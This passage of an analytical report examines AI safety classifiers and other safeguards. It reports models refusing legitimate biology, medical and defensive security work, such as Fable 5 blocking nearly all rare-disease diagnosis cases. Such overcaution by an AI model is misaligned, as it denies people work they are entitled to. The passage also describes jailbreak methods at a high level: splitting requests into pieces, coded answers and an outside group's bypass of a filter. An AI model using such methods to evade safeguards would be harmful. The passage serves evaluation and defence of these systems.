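The "constitution" is a list, in ordinary language, of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow and the kinds they should block. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing a recipe for mustard but blocking one for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write many prompts and answers, some allowed and some forbidden. Anthropic translates some of them into other languages and rewrites others in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the training data includes disguised forbidden content. It then trains the classifiers on these examples and, to reduce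 false positives, on harmless queries from a contractor.

The 2025 version had two classifiers. One scored the user's prompt, and the other scored Claude's answer as Claude produced it, so it could stop an answer partway through. To change what the classifiers block, Anthropic edits the list, generates new examples and retrains the classifiers.

### The first tests

In the first test, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months attacking a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that got detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. Nobody found one, but the prototype took a lot of compute to run and refused too many harmless requests.

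Anthropic then built a version of the classifiers that used less compute and tested it on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The share of prompts that succeeded fell from 86 percent without the classifiers to 4.4 percent with them. The classifiers increased compute use by 23.7 percent. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, but this increase was not statistically significant.

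Human attackers can adapt to a filter, unlike a fixed set of prompts. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack the system with eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 people who got past at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak.

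The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, while a real attacker would have to find out by following its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas it could repair a live system as soon as it noticed an attack.

### Scoring the question and answer together

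Further testing exposed two weaknesses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes them and the system Anthropic built to fix them. Some attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces. Others got the model to disguise its answer, which a classifier that scored only the answer could then miss. Glukhov and colleagues' theorem about coded answers is based on this second weakness.

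These tricks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2 percent of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 49 percent under one attack and 32.3 percent under another. The difference between the two attacks worries Cunningham and colleagues because it suggests that attackers could develop methods that degrade the answers less.

The first change replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier". It scored the prompt, then scored the answer a few tokens at a time as it was generated, always together with the prompt. This used 50 percent more compute than the old pair because a larger model now checked the answers.

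To reduce the compute needed, Anthropic added a first stage. A small classifier, about a third of the size of the main one, screens every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 10 percent of traffic, to the main classifier. If the main classifier uses 3 units of compute per exchange, screening uses 1 unit and the second check adds 0.3 on average, for a total of 1.3. A false alarm in the first stage leads only to a second check, so Anthropic can set the first threshold low without refusing more users. Together with newer models and faster software, this "cascade" cut compute use to less than a fifth of the exchange classifier's.

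#### Using the model's own activations

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. As Claude processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for harm. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little computation. In an example based on Google's Gemma 3 models, a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

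Training such a probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole conversation. If two conversations start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns to weapons, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50 percent. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most weight to the points where the probe's harm score is highest, so the probe can score the opening as harmless in both cases. They also average the score over 16 tokens so that one odd word doesn't trigger a block.

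In the production system, the probe screens everything and passes about 5.5 percent of traffic to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. The system then combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose that positive scores indicate harm and that the cutoff is zero. If the probe scores an exchange +2 and the classifier scores it −4, the combined score is (0.55 × 2) − (0.45 × 4) = −0.7, and the user gets the answer. Combining the scores works because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the combination let through fewer attacks than either did alone.

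Ball and colleagues' proof about weaker filters doesn't apply to this system, because its probe uses the model's internal activations. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the extra computation is about 1 percent of that needed to run Claude Opus 4.

### How many holes the testers found

Anthropic tested each design by giving people eight questions about weapons and asking them to find one jailbreak that worked on all of them. A language model turned an unguarded model's answer to each question into a grading checklist of key details. A jailbroken answer passed if it scored at least half as many points as the unguarded one. A jailbreak that passed on more than five of the eight questions counted as a "high-risk vulnerability". The maximum bounty was between $25,000 and $35,000, depending on the round.

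Cunningham and colleagues report these results, with costs relative to their own version of the 2025 design:

| Design | Testers' queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 queries | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.01871 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.00885 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.00878 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
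| Production system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.00505 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The discovery rate fell by 73 percent from the first design to the last, but the counts are small. If the production system had been as weak as the cascade, testers would have found an average of 1.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, with a nearly even chance of finding at most one. There is stronger evidence that scoring questions and answers together helps, because testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries against the three newer designs and 13 in 695,000 against the old one.

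The rounds also differed in ways that could have raised or lowered the rate. For the last two designs, Anthropic replaced four of the questions, showed testers the old questions with their rubrics, and gave them free access instead of credits. The extra information probably helped the testers. Free access may have encouraged careless queries, which would lower the rate per thousand queries without making the filter stronger.

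The time needed to break the filters did not rise steadily. One method got answers to all eight questions past the exchange classifier after 100 hours of work. High-risk vulnerabilities in the cascade took an average of 33 hours to find, and the one in the production system took 30 hours.

No participant in the bounty programme found a method that got detailed answers to all eight questions past the cascade, but expert red-teamers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. How often jailbreaks are found therefore depends on the testers as well as the filter. Anthropic also ran the tests and chose the questions itself. All the questions concerned weapons of mass destruction, so the results are a poor guide to how well a filter for fraud or self-harm would work.

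Even a perfect classifier can fail if the software around it has a bug. Cunningham and colleagues found that such bugs sometimes worked as jailbreaks, and they recommend testing the service from end to end.

#### What the refusal rate measures

Anthropic ran the production system alongside real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in December 2025, and it flagged 0.05 percent of queries, or one in 2,000. The company describes this as an 87 percent drop from the original system's 0.38 percent. But the drop is only about a third when measured against the researchers' own version of the 2025 design, which refused 0.073 percent of traffic in the table. The production system also refused more than the cascade did. The rates come from different periods, so small differences may not mean much.

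Anthropic's summary also describes the 0.05 percent as a refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Real requests for weapons are rare, so most of the refusals may well have been mistakes, but the rate alone does not show how many were.

### Tests by outsiders

The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced AI systems, has found a way past the safeguards of every system it has tested. The time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose roughly 40-fold, from minutes to several hours for a later generation of models, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

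The AI Security Institute found dozens of vulnerabilities, including new universal jailbreaks, while working with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological weapons risks. In February 2026, the institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

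Having to do six hours of expert work would probably deter a casual user but not a well-funded group. Automation also weakens the protection if it lets less skilled people repeat what the experts did. The institute's results support Anthropic's claim that filters have become much harder to break, but they also show that bounty programmes can make filters look stronger than they are.

A different kind of outside test compares many classifiers on the same prompts. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* did this with 7,232 prompts from three public collections. The largest consists of real messages to a chatbot, about 7 percent of them toxic. Another includes 250 safe prompts that contain alarming words, to catch classifiers that flag prompts based on vocabulary alone.

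The comparison measured the share of unsafe prompts each classifier caught and the share of safe prompts it allowed. Some classifiers caught more unsafe prompts but also blocked more safe ones, and Artificial Analysis concluded that no single classifier was best for every purpose. For example, a clinic may accept more false alarms than a social network would.

Artificial Analysis carried out the comparison in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes several of the classifiers tested, but says it did the analysis independently. The test covered prompts but not answers, and it did not include Anthropic's classifiers. It used fixed lists of prompts, so it measured accuracy on known examples and not resistance to an attacker who keeps changing the wording.

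### False positives in biology

A filter that refuses only one query in 2,000 can still refuse many of the queries specialists send, because that rate is an average over everyone who uses the service. Suppose that one query in 1,000 comes from a scientist who designs proteins. If a filter refused half of those queries and no others, its overall refusal rate would still be 0.05 percent. Measuring how a filter affects specialists requires testing it on their work.

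*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested how 19 models responded to protein-design requests in May 2026. It used 141 prompts in sets of three. The prompts in each set asked for help with the same task on different proteins: an ordinary human one, one from a dangerous germ, and one from a tightly controlled organism or toxin. Each model received every prompt five times.

| Model | Ordinary human proteins refused | Most tightly controlled proteins refused |
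|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many of the harmless requests as its predecessor. The predecessor had already refused all of the riskiest requests, so the extra refusals brought no benefit on this test. No prompt in the test tried to disguise a harmful request, so the extra refusals might still help against jailbreaks.

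Grok 4.20 refused very few of the harmless requests, but it refused all 15 requests in a separate, openly harmful set. A model can evidently refuse open requests for harm without refusing most ordinary protein science. Refusals also depended on the task. The four Claude models in the test refused 10 percent of requests to predict the structure of an ordinary human protein, but 84 percent of requests to design an enzyme.

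These figures cover everything between the user and the answer, including the model's own training to refuse, so they don't isolate the classifiers' effect. Some refusals in the riskiest group may also have been false positives, because those prompts described legitimate research.

#### The launch of Fable 5

Some false positives are deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", in which the company sets a classifier to block requests that are probably harmless to catch more harmful ones. The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because a jailbreak that gets a request slightly past the filter may produce only a harmless response.

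Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, had a much larger margin than earlier models. Anthropic later acknowledged in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. The company judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and it did not want to delay the release while it refined the filter. When the classifier blocked a request, a less capable Claude model was supposed to answer instead.

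*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often Fable 5 refused medical questions. It refused 17.4 percent of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. It answered 96.6 percent of the others correctly, so it could probably have answered the refused questions too. On RareBench, a test that asks for likely diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, it refused 1,115 of 1,122 cases. Two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5 refused none of the RareBench cases and at most 0.4 percent of the exam questions.

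The RareBench prompt told the model to act as a decision-support system for a specialist doctor. Okonkwo and colleagues retried the refused cases with plainer wording, but Fable 5 still refused 90.7 percent of them. It refused nearly all the cases in a collection of mostly inherited metabolic disorders in children, but only about half in a collection of mostly autoimmune diseases in adults. Okonkwo and colleagues attribute these two rates to the original wording, but combined, they match the total for the plainer wording.

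Okonkwo and colleagues asked each question only once under each wording and could not determine what caused the refusals. The classifier is the most likely cause, given Anthropic's later account of its broad filter. All 1,945 refusals across the study's eight question sets were returned under Fable 5's name, so the backup model did not help in this test.

In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, then generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's own tests, this cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85 percent. Anthropic checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but its announcement gave no miss rate, so readers can't tell whether or how much the change weakened protection. The classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design,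 which left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research.

### False positives in computer security

Security work poses a harder problem because defenders and attackers often need the same information. For *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), Campbell, Kale and colleagues collected 2,390 prompts from a competition in which students defend live computer networks against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused or gave vague answers to 12.2 percent of them. The rate was 34.3 percent for analysing malicious software and 43.8 percent for "hardening" a system (making it more difficult to attack).

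The models refused 30.5 percent of requests that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 percent of other requests. They refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students explained that they had permission, compared with 11.6 percent of requests without such an explanation. When the researchers removed the explanations from the same requests, the rate fell to 13.7 percent. This may be because attackers often claim to have permission too, and the models have learned to treat such claims as a warning sign.

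These refusals came from the models' own training, not from separate classifiers, and newer models may behave differently. But a classifier also cannot distinguish a defender from an attacker if both send identical text, so the provider needs other evidence of who is asking.

Anthropic says it intends Fable 5's security classifiers to allow debugging, secure coding and malware analysis, and to block the development of exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). It also blocks much of the low-risk work in between as a safety margin. At launch, the classifiers seem to have blocked more than intended. The security specialist Matt Suiche reported that asking for secure code triggered them, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM, said that even asking the model to read a blog post could trigger them. These individual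 reports don't show how often such errors happened.

Within days of the launch, the US government learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed the broad filters, getting Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, show how to exploit one. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for nearly three weeks. The company argued that the bypass was minor because several weaker models could find the same flaws. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique more than 99 percent of the time but flags harmless coding and debugging more often. According to Anthropic, government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extremely strong.

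Secrecy can reduce false positives, but users then cannot tell when a filter has affected their work. Anthropic initially hid a third set of Fable 5 safeguards, which covered the development of advanced AI models. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's explanation that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic later called this the wrong trade-off and made the safeguards visible.

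A later version, Fable 5.1, interrupts security work less. Logan Kelly, writing on the software company Waxell's website, quotes Anthropic's estimate that users of its coding tool will see about 60 percent fewer interventions per session. Anthropic also began letting the model look for software vulnerabilities, so part of the reduction may come from a more permissive rule rather than a more accurate classifier.

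## Trials and natural experiments on time limits

A time limit can prevent harm only if harm rises with the time people spend and the limit reduces that time. Several trials provide evidence on whether harm rises with time spent using chatbots. The largest body of data on whether limits reduce use comes from video games, because China restricted children's playing time years before any company restricted children's time with chatbots.

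### Time spent and loneliness

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI ran with 981 people. Participants agreed to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers measured their loneliness, how much they socialised with other people, their emotional dependence on the chatbot, and "problematic use", meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

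The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and also to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic, which made nine groups. They did not assign anyone an amount of time beyond the daily minimum.

People who used the chatbot for longer each day were lonelier at the end, socialised less, depended on it more and had more problematic use, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting scores. But this is a correlation, so longer use may not have caused these outcomes. For example, someone who falls out with a friend in the second week may become lonelier and also chat more, and adjusting for loneliness in the first week doesn't account for that.

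Daily use was also very low, averaging 5.3 minutes overall and under 28 minutes for the heaviest user. The break reminder in ChatGPT for Teens appears after 90 minutes, and Character.AI's cap for minors started at two hours, so this trial can't show what happens at the levels of use where such rules take effect.

The randomly assigned format did affect how long people talked. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes per day, neutral-voice users 5.6 and expressive-voice users 6.2. With time held constant, both voice groups ended up less lonely and less dependent than the text group, but these advantages faded among people who talked for longer. Holding time constant weakens the comparison, though, because format affected time. Six minutes a day was fairly heavy use in the text group but ordinary in the voice groups, so text and voice users who talked for that long may have been different kinds of people.

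Across all the groups, loneliness and socialising both fell slightly over the four weeks. Every participant used a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes, as Fang and colleagues acknowledge.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) did include a group without a chatbot, which played word games for three weeks while other participants talked to a companion chatbot for at least ten minutes on most days. The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others after one and two weeks, but not after three. Ten minutes a day appears harmless on these measures, but this is again little evidence about the effects of three hours a day.

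Surveys can include much heavier users. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that people who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower well-being, especially if they used them intensely. This may be because unhappy people are more likely to look for a companion. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found essentially no direct link between how intensely they used a chatbot at first and their well-being later. Those who spent more time with other people in person had higher well-being, and the paper's main conclusion is that sustained AI companionship predicts less human contact and, through that, lower well-being.

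If that is right, an hour with a chatbot does more damage when it replaces an hour with friends than when it replaces an hour of television, even though both count equally toward a time limit.

### Two weeks without AI

To find out whether AI use causes loneliness, researchers have to change how much people use AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. All had used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and had agreed to abstain for $40 a week. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

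Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group, a small effect that is about enough to move a person of average loneliness from the 50th percentile to the 46th. The 14-day group also met more people in person and felt better supported. Two weeks after the trial, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations among those who answered a follow-up survey. The researchers found no significant effect on mood, broader well-being, or time spent working.

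Most participants had used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3 percent of their recorded conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some said that without it they had asked relatives for recipes or discussed ideas with colleagues. A classifier that looks for emotional dependence is unlikely to flag a request for a recipe. If AI makes people lonelier by replacing many small exchanges with other people, content-aware safeguards will miss the harm because no single conversation contains it.

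That is a good argument for limiting use in general, but the trial gives less support to a daily cap. People who had held their accounts for longer benefited more from giving up AI, but people who had spent more time per day with it did not. A cap restricts heavy daily users and doesn't affect someone who has asked ChatGPT three questions a day for years. However, the comparison by daily time was imprecise and could have missed a difference almost as large as the average benefit.

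There are other reasons for caution. About 14 percent of the 14-day group dropped out, compared with 26 percent of the one-day group, though Zhao and colleagues got similar results after adjusting for this. A fifth of those who finished the 14 days had used AI at some point during them. Participants also knew which group they were in, which could have influenced their questionnaire answers enough to matter for an effect this small. And giving up AI altogether is different from cutting down, because someone who goes from three hours a day to two can still ask ChatGPT whenever they want a recipe.

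Zhao and colleagues do not recommend abstention as a policy, because AI also helps people get things done. They would rather developers design assistants that encourage people to work with each other.

### Long conversations

The length of a conversation can also affect the chatbot. In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards are sometimes less reliable in long conversations, because parts of the model's safety training may degrade as the exchange grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but give an answer that breaks its rules many messages later.

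In February 2023, Microsoft noticed that in sessions of 15 or more questions, its new Bing chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies in a tone the company hadn't intended. Microsoft thought that long sessions confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the user's tone.

These are companies' descriptions of their own products, and neither gives failure rates by conversation length, which makes it hard to choose a cut-off. If failures become common after 20 messages, a cap of 20 would help a great deal, but if they rise slowly over several hundred, the same cap would interrupt many people with little benefit.

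Both descriptions concern the length of a single conversation, so they support a cap on turns per session much more than a cap on hours per day. A person who has twelve ten-minute chats in a day uses the service for two hours without having a long conversation.

Clearing a conversation may protect the model's safety training but also delete the information a content-aware safeguard needs most. Suppose someone mentions suicide in the fourth turn of a chat and reaches a limit in the fifth. Unless the provider carries something over, the model in the next chat has no record of the first. OpenAI said in the same statement that it was researching how to make ChatGPT respond appropriately when a person expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later opens another.

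OpenAI has mostly tried to fix its content-aware safeguards. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, the company later reported that an updated model was more than 95 percent reliable even in longer and more difficult conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced further changes to help the model notice risk that builds gradually through subtle cues. A model needs the earlier messages to notice such a pattern, and a strict turn limit removes them. If OpenAI's reliability figure holds up in ordinary use, it also weakens the case for capping conversations at all.

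### China's limits on gaming

In November 2019, the Chinese government required online game companies to stop anyone under 18 from playing for more than 1.5 hours a day, or 3 hours on public holidays. Minors could not play at all between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. In September 2021, the government cut the allowance to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., and only on Fridays, weekends and public holidays.

*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of China's 2019 limits on playtime. It used data from Unity, a company whose software many developers use to build games and track playtime. The data covered 7.04 billion hours of play in China, more than 2.4 billion player profiles and over a million games. The study period ran from 11 weeks before the 2019 rules to 11 weeks after, ending in mid-January 2020 to avoid the effects of the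 pandemic.

The researchers registered their definition of heavy play before downloading the data. A profile counted as heavy in a given week if it was used to play for at least four hours a day on at least six days. A minor could not reach this threshold in games that complied with the rules.

On average, 0.77 percent of profiles were heavy in the weeks before the rules and 0.88 percent in the weeks after. Zendle and colleagues compared the two with an odds ratio. The odds of heavy play are the share of profiles that are heavy divided by the share that are not, so the calculation is:

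odds ratio = (0.0088 / 0.9912) / (0.0077 / 0.9923) ≈ 1.14

A ratio of 1 would mean no change. With billions of profiles, even a trivial difference is statistically significant, so the researchers decided in advance to treat an increase as meaningful only if the ratio was at least 2.0. The equivalent threshold for a reduction is 0.5, or roughly half as much heavy play. They therefore didn't interpret 1.14 as a real increase, but there was no sign of a decrease either. None of the 121 pairs of one week before and one week after differed by a factor of two.

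They tried several other ways of finding an effect:

- Average playing time per profile rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week.
- Heavy play rose by more in Belgium, Poland, Russia and Sweden, which had no such rules, so the Chinese increase was probably ordinary fluctuation.
- A comparison with players elsewhere in East Asia showed no significant change in either heavy play or average time.
- Among 10,000 profiles that were active in every one of the 22 weeks, the odds of heavy play were 1.25 times as high under the rules, after allowing for a general tendency to play a game less as time goes on.
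- Around the stricter 2021 rules, the share of heavy profiles rose from 0.44 to 0.59 percent.

#### Could the data have shown a success?

The data did not include players' ages, and most players were presumably adults, whom the rules did not affect. Zendle and colleagues cite a report from Tencent, China's largest game company, that minors accounted for 6.4 percent of playing time on its games in September 2020.

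Suppose minors also accounted for 6.4 percent of the heavy profiles, and the 2019 rules stopped all of them from playing heavily. The share of heavy profiles would have fallen from 0.77 percent to 0.72 percent, an odds ratio of 0.94. The observed change was an increase more than twice as large, and similar changes happened in countries without any rules. Complete success would have lowered the odds ratio to 0.5 only if minors had made up about half of all heavy profiles.

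Tencent's figure dates from after the rules started, when the company said it was enforcing them, so the share may have been higher before. Minors may also be more common in the kind of games Unity tracks. But unless they were far more common, the study could not have distinguished complete success of the rules from complete failure. Averages have the same problem because they also mix adults with minors.

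Zendle and colleagues acknowledge that children could have played less while adults played more, but they still think the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective. The data support only the weaker conclusion that the rules did not cause a large fall in heavy play across all ages. A rule for minors could not be expected to cause such a fall.

Unity's data also cover only part of the industry, mostly mobile games from small developers. Large companies such as Tencent had the staff to check ages and were obvious targets for the government, while tens of thousands of small companies may not have complied. If children switched from large companies' games to those of small developers, the Unity data could show more play even if children's total playing time fell.

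Another difficulty is that each profile covers a single game. A child who played two games for three hours a day each would appear as two moderate players. There were more profiles than people in China, so many people must have had several.

#### Borrowed accounts

Children could also get around the rules by playing on an adult's account. This is the reverse of account splitting, because several people share one account. Zendle and colleagues describe it as a known loophole but could not measure how often it happened.

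If children were borrowing adults' accounts, total playing time would stay about the same, some adult accounts would log more hours, and there would be no surge of new accounts. New game installations fell from 1.40 billion in the weeks before the rules to 1.30 billion in the weeks after. That makes it unlikely that large numbers of children created new accounts, but it is equally consistent with children borrowing accounts, small companies ignoring the rules, and children obeying them.

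Children could also have used a virtual private network to appear to be in another country. The sample of 10,000 regular players included profiles that appeared to leave China after the rules began, and heavy play did not decrease in that sample either.

From 2011 to 2021, South Korea barred game companies from serving under-16s between midnight and early morning. An analysis that Zendle and colleagues cite suggested that the ban did not reduce playing time, but the analysis relied on self-reports, which are often inaccurate.

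This evidence shows that an effective cap needs a reliable way to identify who is playing, and that all companies have to apply it. It doesn't prove that mandatory caps fail. A single chatbot provider can apply a rule consistently to its own service, but it can't stop a teenager from borrowing a parent's account or switching to a competitor. Stricter identity checks would require users to hand over more personal information.

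### Limits people set for themselves

People who want to cut down on their use have much less reason to evade a limit by borrowing an account. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), the economists Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song tested voluntary limits in a randomised experiment with about 2,000 American smartphone users. Some received an app that let them set daily time limits for their other apps. This group spent about 16 percent less time on social media, web browsing and YouTube than people without this feature, although nobody paid them to use it. The economists estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use.

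They also paid some participants to use these apps less for a few weeks. The reduction partly continued after the payments stopped, which suggests that use is a habit and that a temporary limit can weaken it. The same may be true of chatbots. Two weeks after Zhao and colleagues' trial, people who had given up AI for 14 days reported using it less than the one-day group did. Records from participants who shared their ChatGPT data also showed lower use in the 14-day group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

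The voluntary limit produced a measurable reduction and the Chinese mandate did not, but the comparison is biased against the mandate. The economists could measure the effect on only the people who had received the tool, while Zendle and colleagues had to look for an effect on a minority they couldn't identify.

A voluntary limit also helps only people who think they have a problem. A teenager who considers a chatbot their best friend is unlikely to set one. A mandatory cap applies to that teenager too, but gives them a reason to evade it. The quiet hours in ChatGPT's parental controls fall between the two, since a parent chooses to impose them on the child.

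### Caps and reminders on chatbots

Chatbot companies have tried a turn limit, a daily time limit and a reminder. Each was an opportunity to measure an effect, but there appear to be no public measurements.

#### Bing

Microsoft limited the new Bing to five chat turns per session and 50 per day within about two weeks of launching it. Microsoft's follow-up post, *The new Bing and Edge*, attributes the limits to "a handful of cases" of a kind that the company would not typically find in internal testing. Many users then asked for longer chats to search more effectively, and Microsoft promised to bring them back.

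Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing Sidebar In Stable Edge Browser & Bing Chat Limits Increase* (2023) reported that by 14 March 2023, Bing Chat's limits had risen to 15 turns per session and 150 per day. Microsoft had first noticed trouble at that same session length, so the original limit had left a wide margin.

Microsoft's announcements did not compare the rate of strange replies before and after the cap. A five-turn cap necessarily prevents failures that happen only after the fifteenth turn, so it very probably worked in that narrow sense. The number of failures it prevented is unknown, but "a handful" suggests that it was small compared with the number of ordinary users the cap interrupted.

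#### Character.AI

Character.AI introduced its two-hour limit for minors after the deaths of two teenage users and growing pressure from regulators. According to The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), the company had already tried parental controls and stricter content filters.

The company's explanation is in effect an argument for a content-blind rule. The company was concerned about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). A better classifier won't remove the harm if it comes from the relationship with the chatbot rather than from any particular message.

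The two-hour limit could have made a large difference to some users. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of how young people use the service, mentions reports of teenagers spending up to seven hours a day on it. But the study also says that signing up with a false age was easy and that young people still seemed to be getting access.

The effect of the limit would be hard to measure even with the company's own records. The limit lasted less than four weeks, and the company planned to tighten it during that time. Any change in behaviour could also have been a reaction to the approaching ban on open-ended chat. The ban affected about 10 percent of the service's 20 million users. To find out whether these roughly two million teenagers became happier or lonelier, or moved to another chatbot, a researcher would have had to survey them before and after, as Zhao and colleagues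 did with their participants.

#### ChatGPT

In August 2025, OpenAI began showing users reminders during long ChatGPT sessions. eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* described them as gentle nudges to take a break. The company said it did not aim to hold people's attention, and that spending less time with the product was often a sign it had worked.

OpenAI could show these reminders to a random half of the users who reach the threshold and compare how long each half continues. This would be easier than measuring the effect of China's rules. OpenAI has not reported such a result in its announcements, so the public doesn't know whether people stop, dismiss the message and carry on, or stop for five minutes and return. The lack of a result matters more now that some laws, including China's 2026 rules for chatbots, require reminders or limits.

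A message every 90 minutes that suggests a break may also achieve little if most of the chatbot's replies in between invite another question. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (October 2026) reported on tests with more than 4,000 prompts from before and after the launch of the teen version, and rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. One finding, as Maxwell (2026) summarises it in *ChatGPT for Teens’ Safety Guardrails Fail to Flag Crises or Limit Engagement*, was that the chatbot still encouraged teenagers to keep chatting.

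The content-aware part of the teen version did badly too. The Youth AI Safety Institute linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parents and had its testers explicitly discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating, but no alerts arrived. A dozen or so test accounts can't give a failure rate for real families, but parents can't safely take the absence of an alert to mean nothing is wrong. Quiet hours are much cruder, but a parent can check in a minute that they work.

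### Harmless long use

To count a time limit's false positives, researchers would need a definition of harmful use based on more than hours. They haven't agreed on one even for video games, which they have studied for much longer than AI systems.

Zendle and colleagues describe a dispute among researchers about excessive gaming. Some consider it a common addiction. Others cite large studies in which total playing time explains very little of the variation in well-being, and regard heavy play as a way of coping with other problems. In one set of interviews, people with a gaming disorder said games interfered with what they wanted from life, while serious competitive players said games were part of what they wanted. Both groups may play for the same number of hours, so a limit strict enough to restrain the first group would also end the second group's training.

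The same is probably true of chatbots. Many young people on Character.AI created their own characters, which were among more than ten million on the service. Researchers writing in The Week argue that the ban also ended creative, playful and emotionally expressive experiments. A time limit treats a teenager who spends three hours writing a story with an invented detective the same as one who spends three hours with an invented boyfriend, and both lost access on the same day.

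Some of the users who lost access were very upset. Newser's *Teens Are Mourning Their AI Chatbots* quotes one who had cried "for days". The ban may have taken away something valuable, or the teenager may have become as dependent as the company feared. Both could easily be true, and we can't tell these explanations apart by counting complaints.

The harm done by a false positive depends on the form of the limit. A break reminder takes one click to dismiss. Bing's session cap made users lose their place in the conversation, though they could start a new one at once. A daily cap locks users out for the rest of the day, and it can cut someone off while ChatGPT is directing them to a crisis line. A provider that doesn't know whether long use is harmful therefore has a good reason to start with reminders and limits that users set for themselves, since mistakes do little harm and users can correct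 most of them. The same features make these measures easy to ignore, so they are a poor substitute for a hard limit where the danger from long use is well established.

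## The record of training-compute thresholds

Laws with compute thresholds are based on the assumption that a model trained with more operations is likely to be more dangerous. In late 2026, two leading developers published figures that can be used to check how well this assumption holds.

### What the laws count

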